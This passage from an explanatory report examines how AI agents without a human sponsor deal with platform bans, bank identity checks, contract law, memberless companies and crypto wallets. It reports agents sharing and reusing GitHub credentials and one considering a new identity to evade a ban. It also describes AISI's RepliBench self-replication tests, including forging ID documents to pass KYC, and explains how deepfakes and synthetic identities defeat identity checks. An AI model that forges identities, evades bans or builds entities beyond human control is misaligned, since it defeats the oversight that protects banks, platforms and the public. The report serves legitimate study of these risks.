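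One successful registration can also serve several agents. A Mythos 5 agent publicly posted its GitHub login details with instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that an agent built by a different company had left exposed. GitHub's terms forbid people to share a login, but a site that checks users mainly at sign-up may not detect when someone else starts using an account.

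### What a ban costs

Platforms can close the accounts of users they catch breaking the rules. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, after AISI contacted GitHub about AISI's agents, they worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and suspend the account involved.

A ban can seriously harm a remote worker. If Upwork permanently suspends the designer, she loses her Job Success Score and the clients who found her through it. She can't simply register again, because Upwork may ask for the same identity document. Platforms also look for linked accounts, which share a device, network address, phone number or bank account. If she comes back under a friend's name but uses her old laptop, the platform may close that account too. This method can also catch innocent people, such as a couple who share a computer.

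Someone who lets an agent work through her account also bears the consequences of its mistakes. If the agent sent too many proposals and got the account banned, she would lose her own work on the platform too, while the agent could work for another principal the next day. This gives her a good reason to supervise the agent. GitHub's rule that a human answers for each machine account has the same effect.

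An unsponsored agent has no legal name that a platform can ban. When people publicly challenged its code, AISI's Mythos 5 agent considered continuing under a new identity. On a site that requires only an email address, switching might take a few minutes and another CAPTCHA. People who cause trouble online have always been able to do this too, but they get tired, and each can run only so many accounts at once.

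How much a new name helps an agent depends on why it needs the account. An agent that needs a GitHub account for one afternoon loses almost nothing when GitHub closes it, so bans are weakest against agents that plan to misbehave and leave. An agent trying to earn money honestly on a freelance site would lose its reputation, just as the designer does.

A banned agent may also have trouble returning, because the platform may link its new account to the old one if both use the same server or email provider. A stricter site can enforce a ban by requiring something scarce at registration, such as an identity document, but an unsponsored agent would have struggled to get an account there in the first place.

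### One ban, many copies

Platforms can also block all copies of an agent together, even if thousands of people use them. Remote workers don't face this kind of ban, because a platform that bans one graphic designer has no reason to ban everyone who went to the same college.

Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant, in September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to stop Muse from shopping in its store, Meta declined, and on 20 September Amazon began blocking every customer's copy, whether or not that copy had done anything wrong. Constantin reports that customers who sent Muse to the store saw a popup warning that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use".

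Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself, appeared to store customers' login details and scraped data from their accounts. It also objected that agents skip the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Meta had already said that it keeps passwords and payment details in secure storage, where Muse can't see them. An Amazon spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part.

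Amazon would find it very hard to spot a human assistant shopping from the customer's laptop, and would gain little by trying. An agent product with many users is easier to recognise because its copies run the same software and probably behave in many of the same ways. Amazon blocked Muse even though, by Amazon's account, the agent never identified itself.

A ban affects the customer less than the agent, because she can still do the shopping herself or try a different agent. The developer can also try to get around the ban. When Amazon put up a technical barrier against Perplexity's Comet on 19 August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got past it, according to the complaint described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

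## Know-your-customer checks and bank accounts

The law requires banks to identify their customers, so a bank that skipped the know-your-customer (KYC) check for an AI agent would break the law, even if the agent would be a good customer. Amazon, by contrast, chose to block Muse and could reverse that decision at any time.

Know-your-customer checks are meant to stop people from moving criminal money anonymously. The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, and countries write them into their own laws. FATF's recommendations (2012), amended many times since, cover company ownership and the reporting of suspicious transactions, among other things. In the United States, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes many of the detailed rules. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions*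 (2016) explains that the agency made a rule about company accounts because banks had not been required to know who was behind a company, which let criminals and corrupt rulers "access the financial system anonymously".

FinCEN wrote its know-your-customer rules with criminals in mind, not software. The rules exclude AI agents as a side effect, because each one requires a link to a human whom the police could find.

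### What a bank must find out

The main US rule, eCFR's *§ 1020.220 Customer identification program requirements for banks*, normally requires a bank to obtain a person's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for them. Americans must give a taxpayer number, usually a Social Security number, but foreigners can give a passport number instead.

The bank must then verify these details well enough to form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It can choose how to do this, such as by asking for an unexpired passport or driving licence or, without documents, by comparing what the customer typed with a credit bureau's records or a public database. Selfies and liveness checks are not in the rule, but it requires procedures for customers who never appear in person, and a selfie is one way to verify them.

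Each bank designs its own check, so some are probably easier to pass than others. Our designer has little reason to care about these differences, but anyone with forged papers could look for the bank with the weakest check.

Under the European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, most of which applies from 10 July 2027, a bank must normally verify a customer before opening an account, according to the text on EUR-Lex. It can open the account earlier only if it blocks transactions until verification is complete. A US bank, by contrast, may let a customer use an account while it is still verifying them. If an EU bank can't complete the check, it must turn the customer away or end the relationship. It must also understand what the account is for, which can mean asking where the money will come from, roughly how much there will be and what the customer does for a living.

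### Why an agent can't be the customer

An agent could not truthfully supply most of these details. Its operator can give it a name, but it has no date of birth, home or taxpayer number.

Many people also lack one of these things, and the rules make allowances for them. In the US, a person with no street address can give a next of kin's address. Someone still waiting for a taxpayer number can open an account if the bank confirms that they have applied for one. If a person has no photo document, the bank can check their identity against other records. The EU regulation tells banks how to record stateless people and refugees. These allowances are all for humans, and an agent qualifies for none of them.

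FindLaw's *§ 31.1020.100 Definitions* gives a US definition of a bank's customer. When an individual opens an account for someone who lacks legal capacity, such as a child, or for "an entity that is not a legal person, such as a civic club", the customer is the individual who opened it. The definition doesn't mention AI, but if a bank applied it to an agent, the bank would identify the human who opened the account and wouldn't need to check the agent itself. An agent without a principal would have no one the bank could treat as the customer.

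The EU regulation lists the kinds of customer a bank can identify: humans, legal entities such as companies, trustees and people in similar positions, and other organisations that have legal capacity under national law. An AI agent is none of these. Even for the last kind, the bank must record who has the power to represent the organisation.

EU banks must also identify any person who acts on a customer's behalf and confirm that the customer authorised them. This rule suits an employee who runs her employer's account, but it is less clear how it applies to an agent that pays its principal's bills. Read literally, the duty covers only persons, so a bank might treat the agent as software that the customer uses, much as the Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant.

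EU supervisors may exempt prepaid products from some of these rules if they hold no more than €150, can't be topped up or exchanged for cash or cryptocurrency, and can be used only with the issuer or within its network. An agent could use something like a gift card without identifying itself, but it couldn't receive its earnings on one.

### Companies lead back to people

A company can hold a bank account, so an agent might try to act through one. The obstacle is eCFR's *§ 1010.230 Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, which requires a US bank to identify a company's beneficial owners when the company opens its first account. These are every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, plus one individual with significant responsibility for running it. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance for bank examiners, each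 company covered by the rule has between one and five beneficial owners.

A company must name a human in charge even if nobody holds 25% of its shares. A nonprofit must do the same, although the rule doesn't require the bank to look for its owners. The EU regulation also requires beneficial owners to be natural persons. If a bank in the EU has tried every possible means and still can't find one, it must record that and identify the company's senior managers instead.

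A bank can verify that the people a company names are real, but verifying that they are in charge is harder. The US rule lets a bank rely on what the company says about its owners unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on that information. In August 2026, FinCEN permanently exempted US businesses from reporting their owners to the government. This removed a database that banks had hoped to use for these checks, according to *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks* (Sanneh, 2026). The EU, by contrast, will require banks to consult official registers of owners and normally report any mismatch within 14 days.

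US banks also repeat the check less often now. Under a February 2026 FinCEN order, a bank no longer has to identify a company's owners each time the company opens another account. In November, FinCEN proposed making this change permanent. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number (ITIN) in place of a beneficial owner's Social Security number, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Many people have an ITIN because they can't get a Social Security number, so this would keep out some human business owners. Agents already lack both numbers. The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

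### How an online bank checks identity

Suppose the designer opens an account with an online bank. She types in her details and photographs her driving licence with her phone. Software checks the text on the licence against what she typed, compares the layout with that of genuine licences and looks for signs of editing.

An agent has no driving licence to photograph, so it has to fake a photo of one. This is easier than faking the physical card, because a photo doesn't show much of what makes the card hard to forge, such as the feel of the plastic.

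Some identity checks rely on cryptography instead of images. Modern passports contain a chip with data that the issuing country has digitally signed, and many phones can read it. A forger can't produce the signature without the country's secret key. Government-backed electronic identity schemes also use cryptography. Draft EU rules from February 2026 would make electronic identification the normal method for remote customers. A bank could use an identity document instead only where the electronic method isn't available or the bank can't reasonably expect it, according to Springlex's *Article 7 Verification measures conducted on a non-face-to-face basis* (2026). If the rules take effect in that form, better image generators will be much less useful to an agent in Europe, because it would need someone's real electronic identity, either stolen or lent.

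The bank then looks up the designer in outside records. She has had a phone contract, a credit card and several addresses, so a credit bureau has a file on her that goes back years. An agent has no such file, and neither does a person it has just invented. The missing file may be a harder problem for the agent than the picture of the licence, because generating a convincing image doesn't create a credit history.

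A forger can get round the lookup by stealing a real person's details or by creating a "synthetic identity", which mixes real details with invented ones. Criminals already open accounts with synthetic identities, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Releases AI and Deepfakes Horizon Scan* (2026). Banks can't reject everyone with a thin file, because young people and recent immigrants often have one too.

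Next, the designer takes a selfie, and software compares her face with the photo on her licence. A match shows only that the two pictures contain the same face. An agent that has invented a person can put the same invented face in both. If it is using a stolen identity, it has to imitate the victim's face.

The liveness check is meant to catch this kind of forgery. The bank's app may ask the designer to turn her head or record a few seconds of video, while software looks for signs of a printed photo, a screen, a mask or a generated image. A human fraudster can sit in front of the camera and use software to change their face. An agent, which has no face to film, would have to generate the whole video and pass it off as the output of a camera, so some liveness checks also examine where the video came from.

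The bank, or a company it hires, combines these results with details of the customer's device, network address, email and phone number to produce a risk score. If the score is good, the bank opens the account within minutes. An application with a doubtful score may go to a human reviewer, who can ask for another document or a video call. The designer's ordinary phone and home connection help her here, as they did with bot detection.

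The forgeries also have to be consistent with each other. A face that looks 50 doesn't suit a date of birth in 2004, and an email address created this morning looks odd for someone with a 20-year credit history. An AI agent might be more careful about such details than most human fraudsters, so banks may have to adjust. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has suggested that the sign of fraud may shift from obvious mistakes to "suspicious perfection", according to Finance Magnates' *Three AI Shifts and a $40 Billion Fraud Problem*.

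### RepliBench's simulated check

In 2025, the AI Security Institute tested whether AI agents could pass a simple know-your-customer check. The test was part of *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet without human help. Such a system would need money to rent computers, for example, and a bank account would make money easier to get and use.

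In the "Pass KYC Check" task, the agent had to generate a selfie and a photo of a matching made-up identity document to fool a simple KYC system that AISI had simulated.

AISI ran RepliBench on seven leading models and reported that they failed this task completely. The pictures AISI published help explain why. Models often wrote code to draw an identity card out of shapes and text, and the result looked far too simple. Sometimes they used an image generator instead, or edited a generated image with code.

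The same models did well on other parts of RepliBench. They could navigate the websites of cloud computing providers, choose a suitable machine and handle cryptocurrency transactions. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that the models would face significant barriers to using the traditional financial system "without human enablers".

Better image generators had come out since AISI ran the test, and it predicted that scores on the KYC task would improve substantially with new models. If AISI was right, the models failed because they weren't capable enough. The simulated check tested only whether the pictures were convincing, so it couldn't detect that the models also had no legal identity.

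The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows a large improvement on 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute gave no separate score for the KYC task, and it is unclear whether the task was among the 11, so these figures can't confirm the prediction.

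They are also more than a year old. Image generators have improved a lot since then, and a leading model at the end of 2026 could probably produce a matching selfie and identity card good enough for a check as simple as AISI's. A bank's check would still be harder. AISI's task, as AISI describes it, covered the document picture and the face match. It didn't require a credit history or a live video, and a failed attempt had no consequences. AISI warns that the tasks are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in the real world.

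### What human fraudsters have shown

Better evidence on real checks comes from attempts to cheat them. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) agreed a study of AI and deepfakes in October 2025. FATF (2025) warned that criminals can exploit generative AI and AI agents and make deepfakes at scale. Plenitude Consulting's summary of the study reports that criminals already use deepfakes to get past biometric checks and digital identity verification.

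Ben Cooper, head of risk and financial crime at the law firm TLT, says in the firm's *FATF Horizon Scan* that "easy-to-use deepfake kits" can now fool facial recognition when a customer signs up. The *Horizon Scan* also warns that even unsophisticated criminals can run large scams this way.

It is hard to tell how often know-your-customer checks fail. A bank can count only the forgeries it detects, and this sample is biased because it omits the forgeries that worked until something else exposes them. If a bank reports twice as many deepfakes as last year, criminals may have tried twice as often, or the bank's detector may have improved. Companies that sell deepfake detectors also have an incentive to report large numbers.

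The criminals in these cases are human, so they can hold a phone up to their own face, borrow a friend's address, buy a stolen passport and talk to a suspicious bank employee. Someone who uses a deepfake kit needs software for only one step and can do the others themselves. An agent working alone would have to manage every step, so a human fraudster's success doesn't show that an agent could succeed.

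An agent can submit many more forged applications than a person can. Suppose a bank's check stops 98% of them. If an agent submitted 100, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through, the probability that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

That figure is lower in practice because real applications aren't independent. A company that checks identities for several banks can notice when the same face, device or document background appears under another name. The agent would need new forgeries each time, including an identity that passes the database lookup. But as with CAPTCHAs, a persistent agent that needs only one account could still get past a check that stops nearly every attempt.

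### After the account opens

An agent that opened an account with forged papers would still face checks afterwards. Under the eCFR, US banks must monitor accounts to find and report suspicious transactions, and update customer information where the risk justifies it. The EU regulation requires banks to check that a customer's transactions fit what they know about the customer's business and, where necessary, the source of the money.

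The answers on the application form matter for as long as the account is open. Say an agent has claimed to be a freelance designer who earns $3,000 a month. If forty strangers pay money into the account in its first week and the agent sends it all abroad the same day, the bank has reason to ask questions. It might ask for invoices or a contract, which have to match everything the agent submitted before. An agent that had designed websites could produce invoices for real work, but they would be in the name of someone who doesn't exist.

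A bank that closes an agent's account may not explain why. FATF's recommendations include one against "tipping-off", which means letting a customer know that the bank has reported them to the authorities. The agent may never learn which transaction caused the trouble, which would make it harder to do better next time. When an agent fails a CAPTCHA, by comparison, it usually finds out at once and can try something else.

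When monitoring accounts, banks may mistakenly freeze one whose owner has done nothing wrong. A human designer could then show her passport, send in her tax return, complain to a regulator or sue. An agent with a forged identity can't safely do any of these, because each could lead someone to examine the forgery more closely. It therefore risks losing any money it keeps in the account.

Monitoring works less well against an agent that behaves like an ordinary customer. If the agent received a few payments a month from real clients and spent them on renting a server, its account would look much like those of many freelancers and might last for years. Large or fast movements of money are more likely to attract attention, so monitoring limits what an agent can do with an account even when it doesn't reveal who opened the account.

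Monitoring can also affect an agent that is acting legitimately for a customer. Suppose the customer normally uses her account to buy groceries and pay for design software. If her agent makes 200 small payments overnight, the bank's software could flag them as fraud and block her card. She can probably resolve this with a phone call, but until she does, neither she nor any copy of her agent can spend from the account.

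## Legal personhood, contracts and companies

A remote web designer is a legal person, so she can sue a bank that wrongly freezes her account, and a court can hold her to a promise to build a website. An AI agent can write the same promise and click the same button to agree, and the result is often a valid contract. But the contract binds a person or company behind the agent, never the agent.

### Contracts made by software

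The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every US state except New York has adopted, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, that state's version of the main rule, allows two such programs to make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". If the designer's agent buys a font from an online shop while she sleeps, she has bought the font, even if nobody at the shop reviewed the sale.

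The rule refers to the electronic agents "of the parties", which implies that each program acts for a party. The federal E-SIGN Act is more explicit. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2004), a court can't reject a contract just because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act's definitions, published by govinfo, describe an electronic signature as something a person adopts with the intent to sign, and they list individuals, corporations, trusts, partnerships and similar bodies as persons. Software isn't listed, so an agent's click can only count as someone else's signature.

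The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, which has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under the law's text and official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), the parties can agree in advance how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". According to the guide, courts should look for the person with the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

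The model law also covers purchases the user didn't expect. Suppose the designer tells her agent to buy a font licence for about $40 and it accepts a company-wide licence for $4,000. The purchase still counts as hers. An optional article would let her avoid the purchase only if she couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. An ordinary online shop has no way of knowing what she told her agent, so she would probably have to pay unless another law, such as a consumer's right to cancel, applied.

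Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a more expensive case of unexpected software behaviour in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2, a trading firm, used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine cut off the program's price data, and it fell back on a price its programmer had set for such cases. It sold ether for bitcoin at roughly 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose positions Quoine's software was closing automatically. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

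Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had known about it, which could make a contract void. But no human was involved when the trades happened. The majority therefore asked what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the program and the trades. He hadn't known that anyone would buy at those prices by mistake, so the contracts stood.

This approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, as B2C2's did. It is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because nobody writes its prices into the code. The designer might not learn about a deal until the agent has closed it, and the model's developer would know even less. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine a person's state of mind in such cases, but left the matter to judges.

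In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. He couldn't, and Air Canada refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found this remarkable. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$650 in damages. The ruling follows the same principle that a business answers for its software, although it concerned negligent misrepresentation rather than how contracts are made.

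English lawyers have reached a similar view. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued its final statement on harm caused by AI in July 2026. According to the law firm Freshfields, the statement starts from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and can't be liable themselves. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026) adds that a business can't avoid responsibility for false information simply because a chatbot produced it.

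An agent acting for a principal can make contracts that are as enforceable as the principal's own. For an agent without a principal, a court would look for a human who set the agent running or gained from the deal. If it found no one, one side would have no party, and there would probably be no contract to enforce.

### What a non-person can't do

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, describes legal personality as "a bundle of rights and obligations" in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). Different legal persons can have different bundles. A company can own a building, for example, but it can't vote.

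An agent can control things without owning them. An agent that holds the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money, but it has no property right to assert if a thief copies the key. It doesn't own its work either. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US federal appeals court held that a machine can't be the author of a copyrighted work. A logo designed entirely by an agent might therefore belong to nobody, and anyone could copy it.

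Employing people and buying insurance both depend on contracts. An agent can offer someone $20 to photograph a shop front, but if it has no principal, the worker has nobody to claim unpaid wages from, and nobody is responsible for payroll taxes or a workplace injury. An insurer can cover a business that uses agents, but the business is the policyholder. An agent without a principal can't buy the liability cover that some clients require.

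Being impossible to sue is often a disadvantage, as the economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Someone who can be sued can make a promise that others will rely on, because breaking it could lead to a lawsuit. The designer's client pays a deposit partly because he could take her to court if she vanished. An unsponsored agent can't offer him that assurance, however honest it is.

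Legal systems create legal personality and can give it to whatever they choose, so they could grant it to AI agents with their current abilities or withhold it however capable agents become. The Law Commission points out that temples in India and a river in New Zealand have a form of it. Temples and rivers need humans to act for them, whereas a capable agent could read its own contracts and draft its own claims.

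### Laws that deny AI personhood

No US state treats an AI system as a legal person. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, a September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers, counts 12 states where bills to prohibit AI personhood have been introduced since 2022. The bills in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have become law.

Idaho's law came first, in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities, and the public debate at the time was mostly about animal rights and environmentalism. Tennessee's law is the newest. The state's Senate passed it 26 to 6 and its House 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

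The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Oklahoma still was not among the four states with a ban in September. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that Adrielle Camuel, a Democratic Kentucky state representative, is proposing a law that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

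The newer bills are more detailed. Missouri's *HB 1769* and Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would both declare AI systems non-sentient and exclude them from the definition of a person. According to AI Frontiers, the recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin list things an AI system may not do, including marrying, owning property, holding corporate office and bearing responsibility for harm.

These laws change little for an agent today, because it has no rights to lose. AI Frontiers argues that their main effect is to constrain US judges, who can develop the law case by case and might otherwise recognise AI personhood one day. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks that existing trends point towards some form of recognition, because law develops by analogy and existing law offers arguments that could be extended to AI.

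England has not banned legal personhood for AI systems and has no plan to grant it. The Law Commission's page on *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* says that its discussion paper makes no proposals for reform. The paper calls AI personality a "perhaps radical" option. The Commission says personality could fill gaps where no human is clearly responsible and give AI systems a reason to avoid causing harm. But it warns that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields", and that a claim against an AI system would mean little unless the system had its own funds. The Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough for legal personality, but expects the idea to come up more often.

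### Companies without members

An agent might not need legal personhood of its own if it could run a company that already has it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American company law already allows this. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a legal person. Its owners, called members, can organise it largely as they like through a contract, the operating agreement.

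Bayern's argument, which he developed in later work, runs as follows:

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. She transfers to the company whatever the software needs, such as money, computers and the rights to its code.
4. She resigns as a member, leaving the company with no members at all.

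The LLC still exists and can own property, sign contracts and sue. Its operating agreement still ties its actions to the software's output, so the software directs a legal person without becoming one, and no human has the right to overrule it.

The last step is hard because a model LLC statute that many states have used dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that founders can change this rule in the operating agreement, since the statute doesn't list it as mandatory. For states that require a member, he suggests forming two LLCs and making each the sole member of the other. Both would then have a member, but no human would own either.

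Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and found it alarming. He argued that it applies to most kinds of company in most countries, not just the LLC. A company can move its registration if its home state or country tightens the rules, and American states compete for registration fees, so they have little reason to tighten them. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so it is hard for them to tell when no person controls one.

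LoPucki expected such entities to do best at crime, because the threat of prison doesn't deter an algorithm. A company would also give the algorithm an identity, so it could trade and build up wealth while its customers assumed they were dealing with people. That identity could help an agent pass checks, since many businesses ask only for a company's name and registration.

Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). The 90-day rule seems meant to give a company time to find a new member after the last one dies or leaves, and a judge might refuse to let founders use it to keep a company memberless indefinitely. Courts apparently haven't had to decide this, so anyone who deals with a memberless company risks learning later that it had dissolved years earlier.

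Another weakness is that Bayern's method needs a cooperative human at the start. An agent can't form the first LLC as a member, because a member has to be a person. Someone must set up the company, hand over the assets and then withdraw, trusting the software to run it. That person acts as the agent's principal long enough to give it most of what it lacks. The method therefore shows how an agent could keep its legal powers after losing its principal, but not how an agent that never had a principal could get them.

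The state bans don't clearly close this route. They deny personhood to the AI system, but in Bayern's arrangement the legal person is the company. AI Frontiers notes that the four enacted laws leave open whether non-persons can run a corporation, and suggests trying it as an experiment. A ban on AI systems holding corporate office would go further, though a founder might argue that the software holds no office and only supplies decisions that the operating agreement makes binding.

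*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a working paper against AI personhood, has a section on "machine corporations". Its recommendations include keeping natural persons in control, registration, and decisions that people can read. Such a rule would address Bayern's argument more directly than a ban on AI personhood, because it would apply to the company.

### DAO companies and the names on the forms

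Some states have written laws for companies run partly by software. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members make decisions and hold money through smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain. Without a legal form, a DAO can't easily sign a lease, and a court might treat its members as partners who are each liable for its debts.

Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that lets a DAO register as an LLC. Founders could originally choose to have the company "algorithmically managed", meaning run by a smart contract. This sounds like what Bayern had in mind, except that the law still requires at least one member. In 2024 Wyoming added a separate form for nonprofit DAOs, which must have at least 100 members. Both laws protect people who want to organise through software and weren't meant for software that operates without any people.

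Forming a company in the US often takes little paperwork. A state usually requires a signature, an address and a registered agent (a person or firm that accepts legal papers for the company, not an AI agent). Another company can often be both the signer and the registered agent, so the public record may not name a human. Human names are harder to avoid in later filings and in other kinds of company.

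| Filing or record | Human name needed? |
|---|---|
| Certificate that forms an LLC in a US state | Usually not |
| Wyoming DAO company | Not necessarily, but it needs at least one member and a registered agent in the state |
| Delaware LLC's contact details | Yes; the company must give its registered agent a human contact |
| Delaware corporation's board | Yes; every director must be human |
| UK company | Yes; at least one director must be human, and the company must disclose who controls it |
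| US federal tax number | Yes; the form asks for a human "responsible party", normally with their own taxpayer number |
| US bank account | Yes; the bank must identify at least one human who runs the company |

A memberless LLC could therefore be registered with a state and still have trouble getting a tax number or a bank account. It could pay a human to sign the forms as the person who controls the company, but that statement would be false unless the human did control it, in which case the agent would again have a principal.

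### The case for economic rights

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that the law should let some future AI systems own property, make contracts and bring claims in their own name. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) defends this mainly as a way to protect people, and the argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious.

They imagine a powerful AI system with goals that people don't share. People can leave it alone, or try to shut it down or retrain it. The system can leave people alone, or try to take power from them. Each side would prefer peace to a fight, but each does better by striking, whatever the other does, because striking first brings an advantage and failing to strike back is a disaster. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and its expected result is a fight that neither side wants.

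Trade could change the result. If the system can sell its work and keep what it earns, peace gives it future income that a fight would destroy, and people gain from continuing to buy. But the system must be able to enforce its contracts. Otherwise people could take the work and refuse to pay, so the system couldn't count on the income. Salib and Goldstein argue that a promise to treat AI systems kindly wouldn't replace enforceable contracts, because people could break it whenever that suited them.

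AI Frontiers also argues that a court can't usefully fine an agent that owns nothing, but that an agent with money or computing power would have something to lose. Companies respond to fines without being conscious, but they do so through humans who fear losing money or going to prison, and it is unclear whether an AI system would react the same way. AI Frontiers concedes this and says that today's language models should not have personhood.

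Economic rights could also make an AI system more dangerous, because owning companies and signing contracts would help a system with bad goals gain wealth and influence. Trade restrains a powerful system only while it expects to gain more from cooperating with people than from taking what they have, so this argument for economic rights is weakest for the most capable systems. Hoel and Aguirre predict that personhood for leading AI systems would be disastrous.

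Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank raises an economic objection to legal personhood for AI. In an abstract reproduced in *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026), he points out that an AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner could split a business among many entities with very little money in each. If a firm with $1 million became 100 AI entities with $10,000 each, someone who suffered $500,000 of harm from one of them could recover only that entity's $10,000. Requiring each entity to hold a minimum amount wouldn't solve the problem, because the owner can choose how much activity to put in each.

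Zucca also notes that many entities would run on the same model, so one defect could make them all cause harm at once. Insurance depends on most customers not having accidents at the same time. He concludes that the developer's incentive matters most, but under current liability rules the developer pays for only a small fraction of the harm its model's defects cause.

Zucca's objection is strong against limited liability for AI entities but weaker against letting an agent sue a client who owes it money, since that would shield no one from liability. A legislature could grant that narrow right without the rest of legal personhood. The four state bans would be an obstacle, because all of them broadly prevent AI systems from holding rights.

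### When a client refuses to pay

Suppose the designer builds a website for $2,000 outside Upwork, with half paid in advance. The client puts the site online and ignores her final invoice.

She can take the client to small claims court without a lawyer. She probably also owns the copyright in the design until she signs it over, so she can demand that he stop using it. Often she won't need to do either, because he knows she could.

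If her agent had done the work, she would be in nearly the same position. The contract would still be hers, so she could bring the claim, and the agent's records of every message might help her prove it. Her claim to the copyright would be weaker if the agent had designed everything itself. She would also have to honour anything the agent had promised the client on her behalf, including promises she didn't know about.

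An unsponsored agent could write an excellent legal claim, but it couldn't bring the claim in its own name. Its operator, if it has one, might say that they were the real party to the contract. That could succeed, but the operator would then be answerable for the agent's work, and the agent would no longer be unsponsored. Otherwise, the agent can send reminders or post a bad review. If it still runs the server, it could take the site offline.

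The agent could ask for the full price in advance, but this moves the risk to the client, who has nobody to sue if the agent takes his $2,000 and delivers nothing. He may want a discount, or choose the designer instead. The agent could also split the job into ten payments of $200, so that neither side ever has much to lose. Over time it could build a reputation that cheating would damage.

For small jobs, lacking legal rights may not cost an agent much. If one client in 20 refused to pay the final $1,000, the agent would lose $50 per job on average and could raise its prices to cover that. Human freelancers lose money this way too. A designer in Nairobi is unlikely to sue a client in Ohio over $1,000, because the case would cost more than the debt. Although she has legal rights, she relies on deposits and reviews, much as the agent does.

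An AI agent's disadvantage relative to a remote human grows with the size of the job. A company that commissions a year of work for $200,000 usually wants an insured supplier that it can sue. It may also want to own the copyright and to pay only after each stage is finished. A human designer could meet those terms by forming a company and buying insurance. An unsponsored agent could do the same work but still be unable to sign the contract.

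## Paying and being paid in cryptocurrency

An agent that can't sue for its fee can still be paid in cryptocurrency. It needs a wallet, which any program can create without permission. The difficulties mostly start when the agent tries to use the money.

### How a wallet works without a name

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Nobody registers as the owner of an address on it. The network moves money out of an address whenever it receives a valid digital signature, so whoever can produce the signature can spend the money. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, the process works like this:

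1. A program picks a random whole number k between 1 and roughly 10⁷⁷. This is the private key.
2. It calculates a public key, K = k × G, where G is a fixed point on a curve and the multiplication follows special rules. This takes a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from K to k.
3. It puts K through a hash function, which turns any input into a scrambled string of fixed length, and keeps the last 20 bytes. That is the address, which it can safely give to anyone who wants to pay.
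4. To spend money, the program writes a transaction with the amount and the destination, and signs it with k. The other computers work out K from the signature, hash it and confirm that it leads to the address the money is coming from. If the address holds enough, they record the payment.

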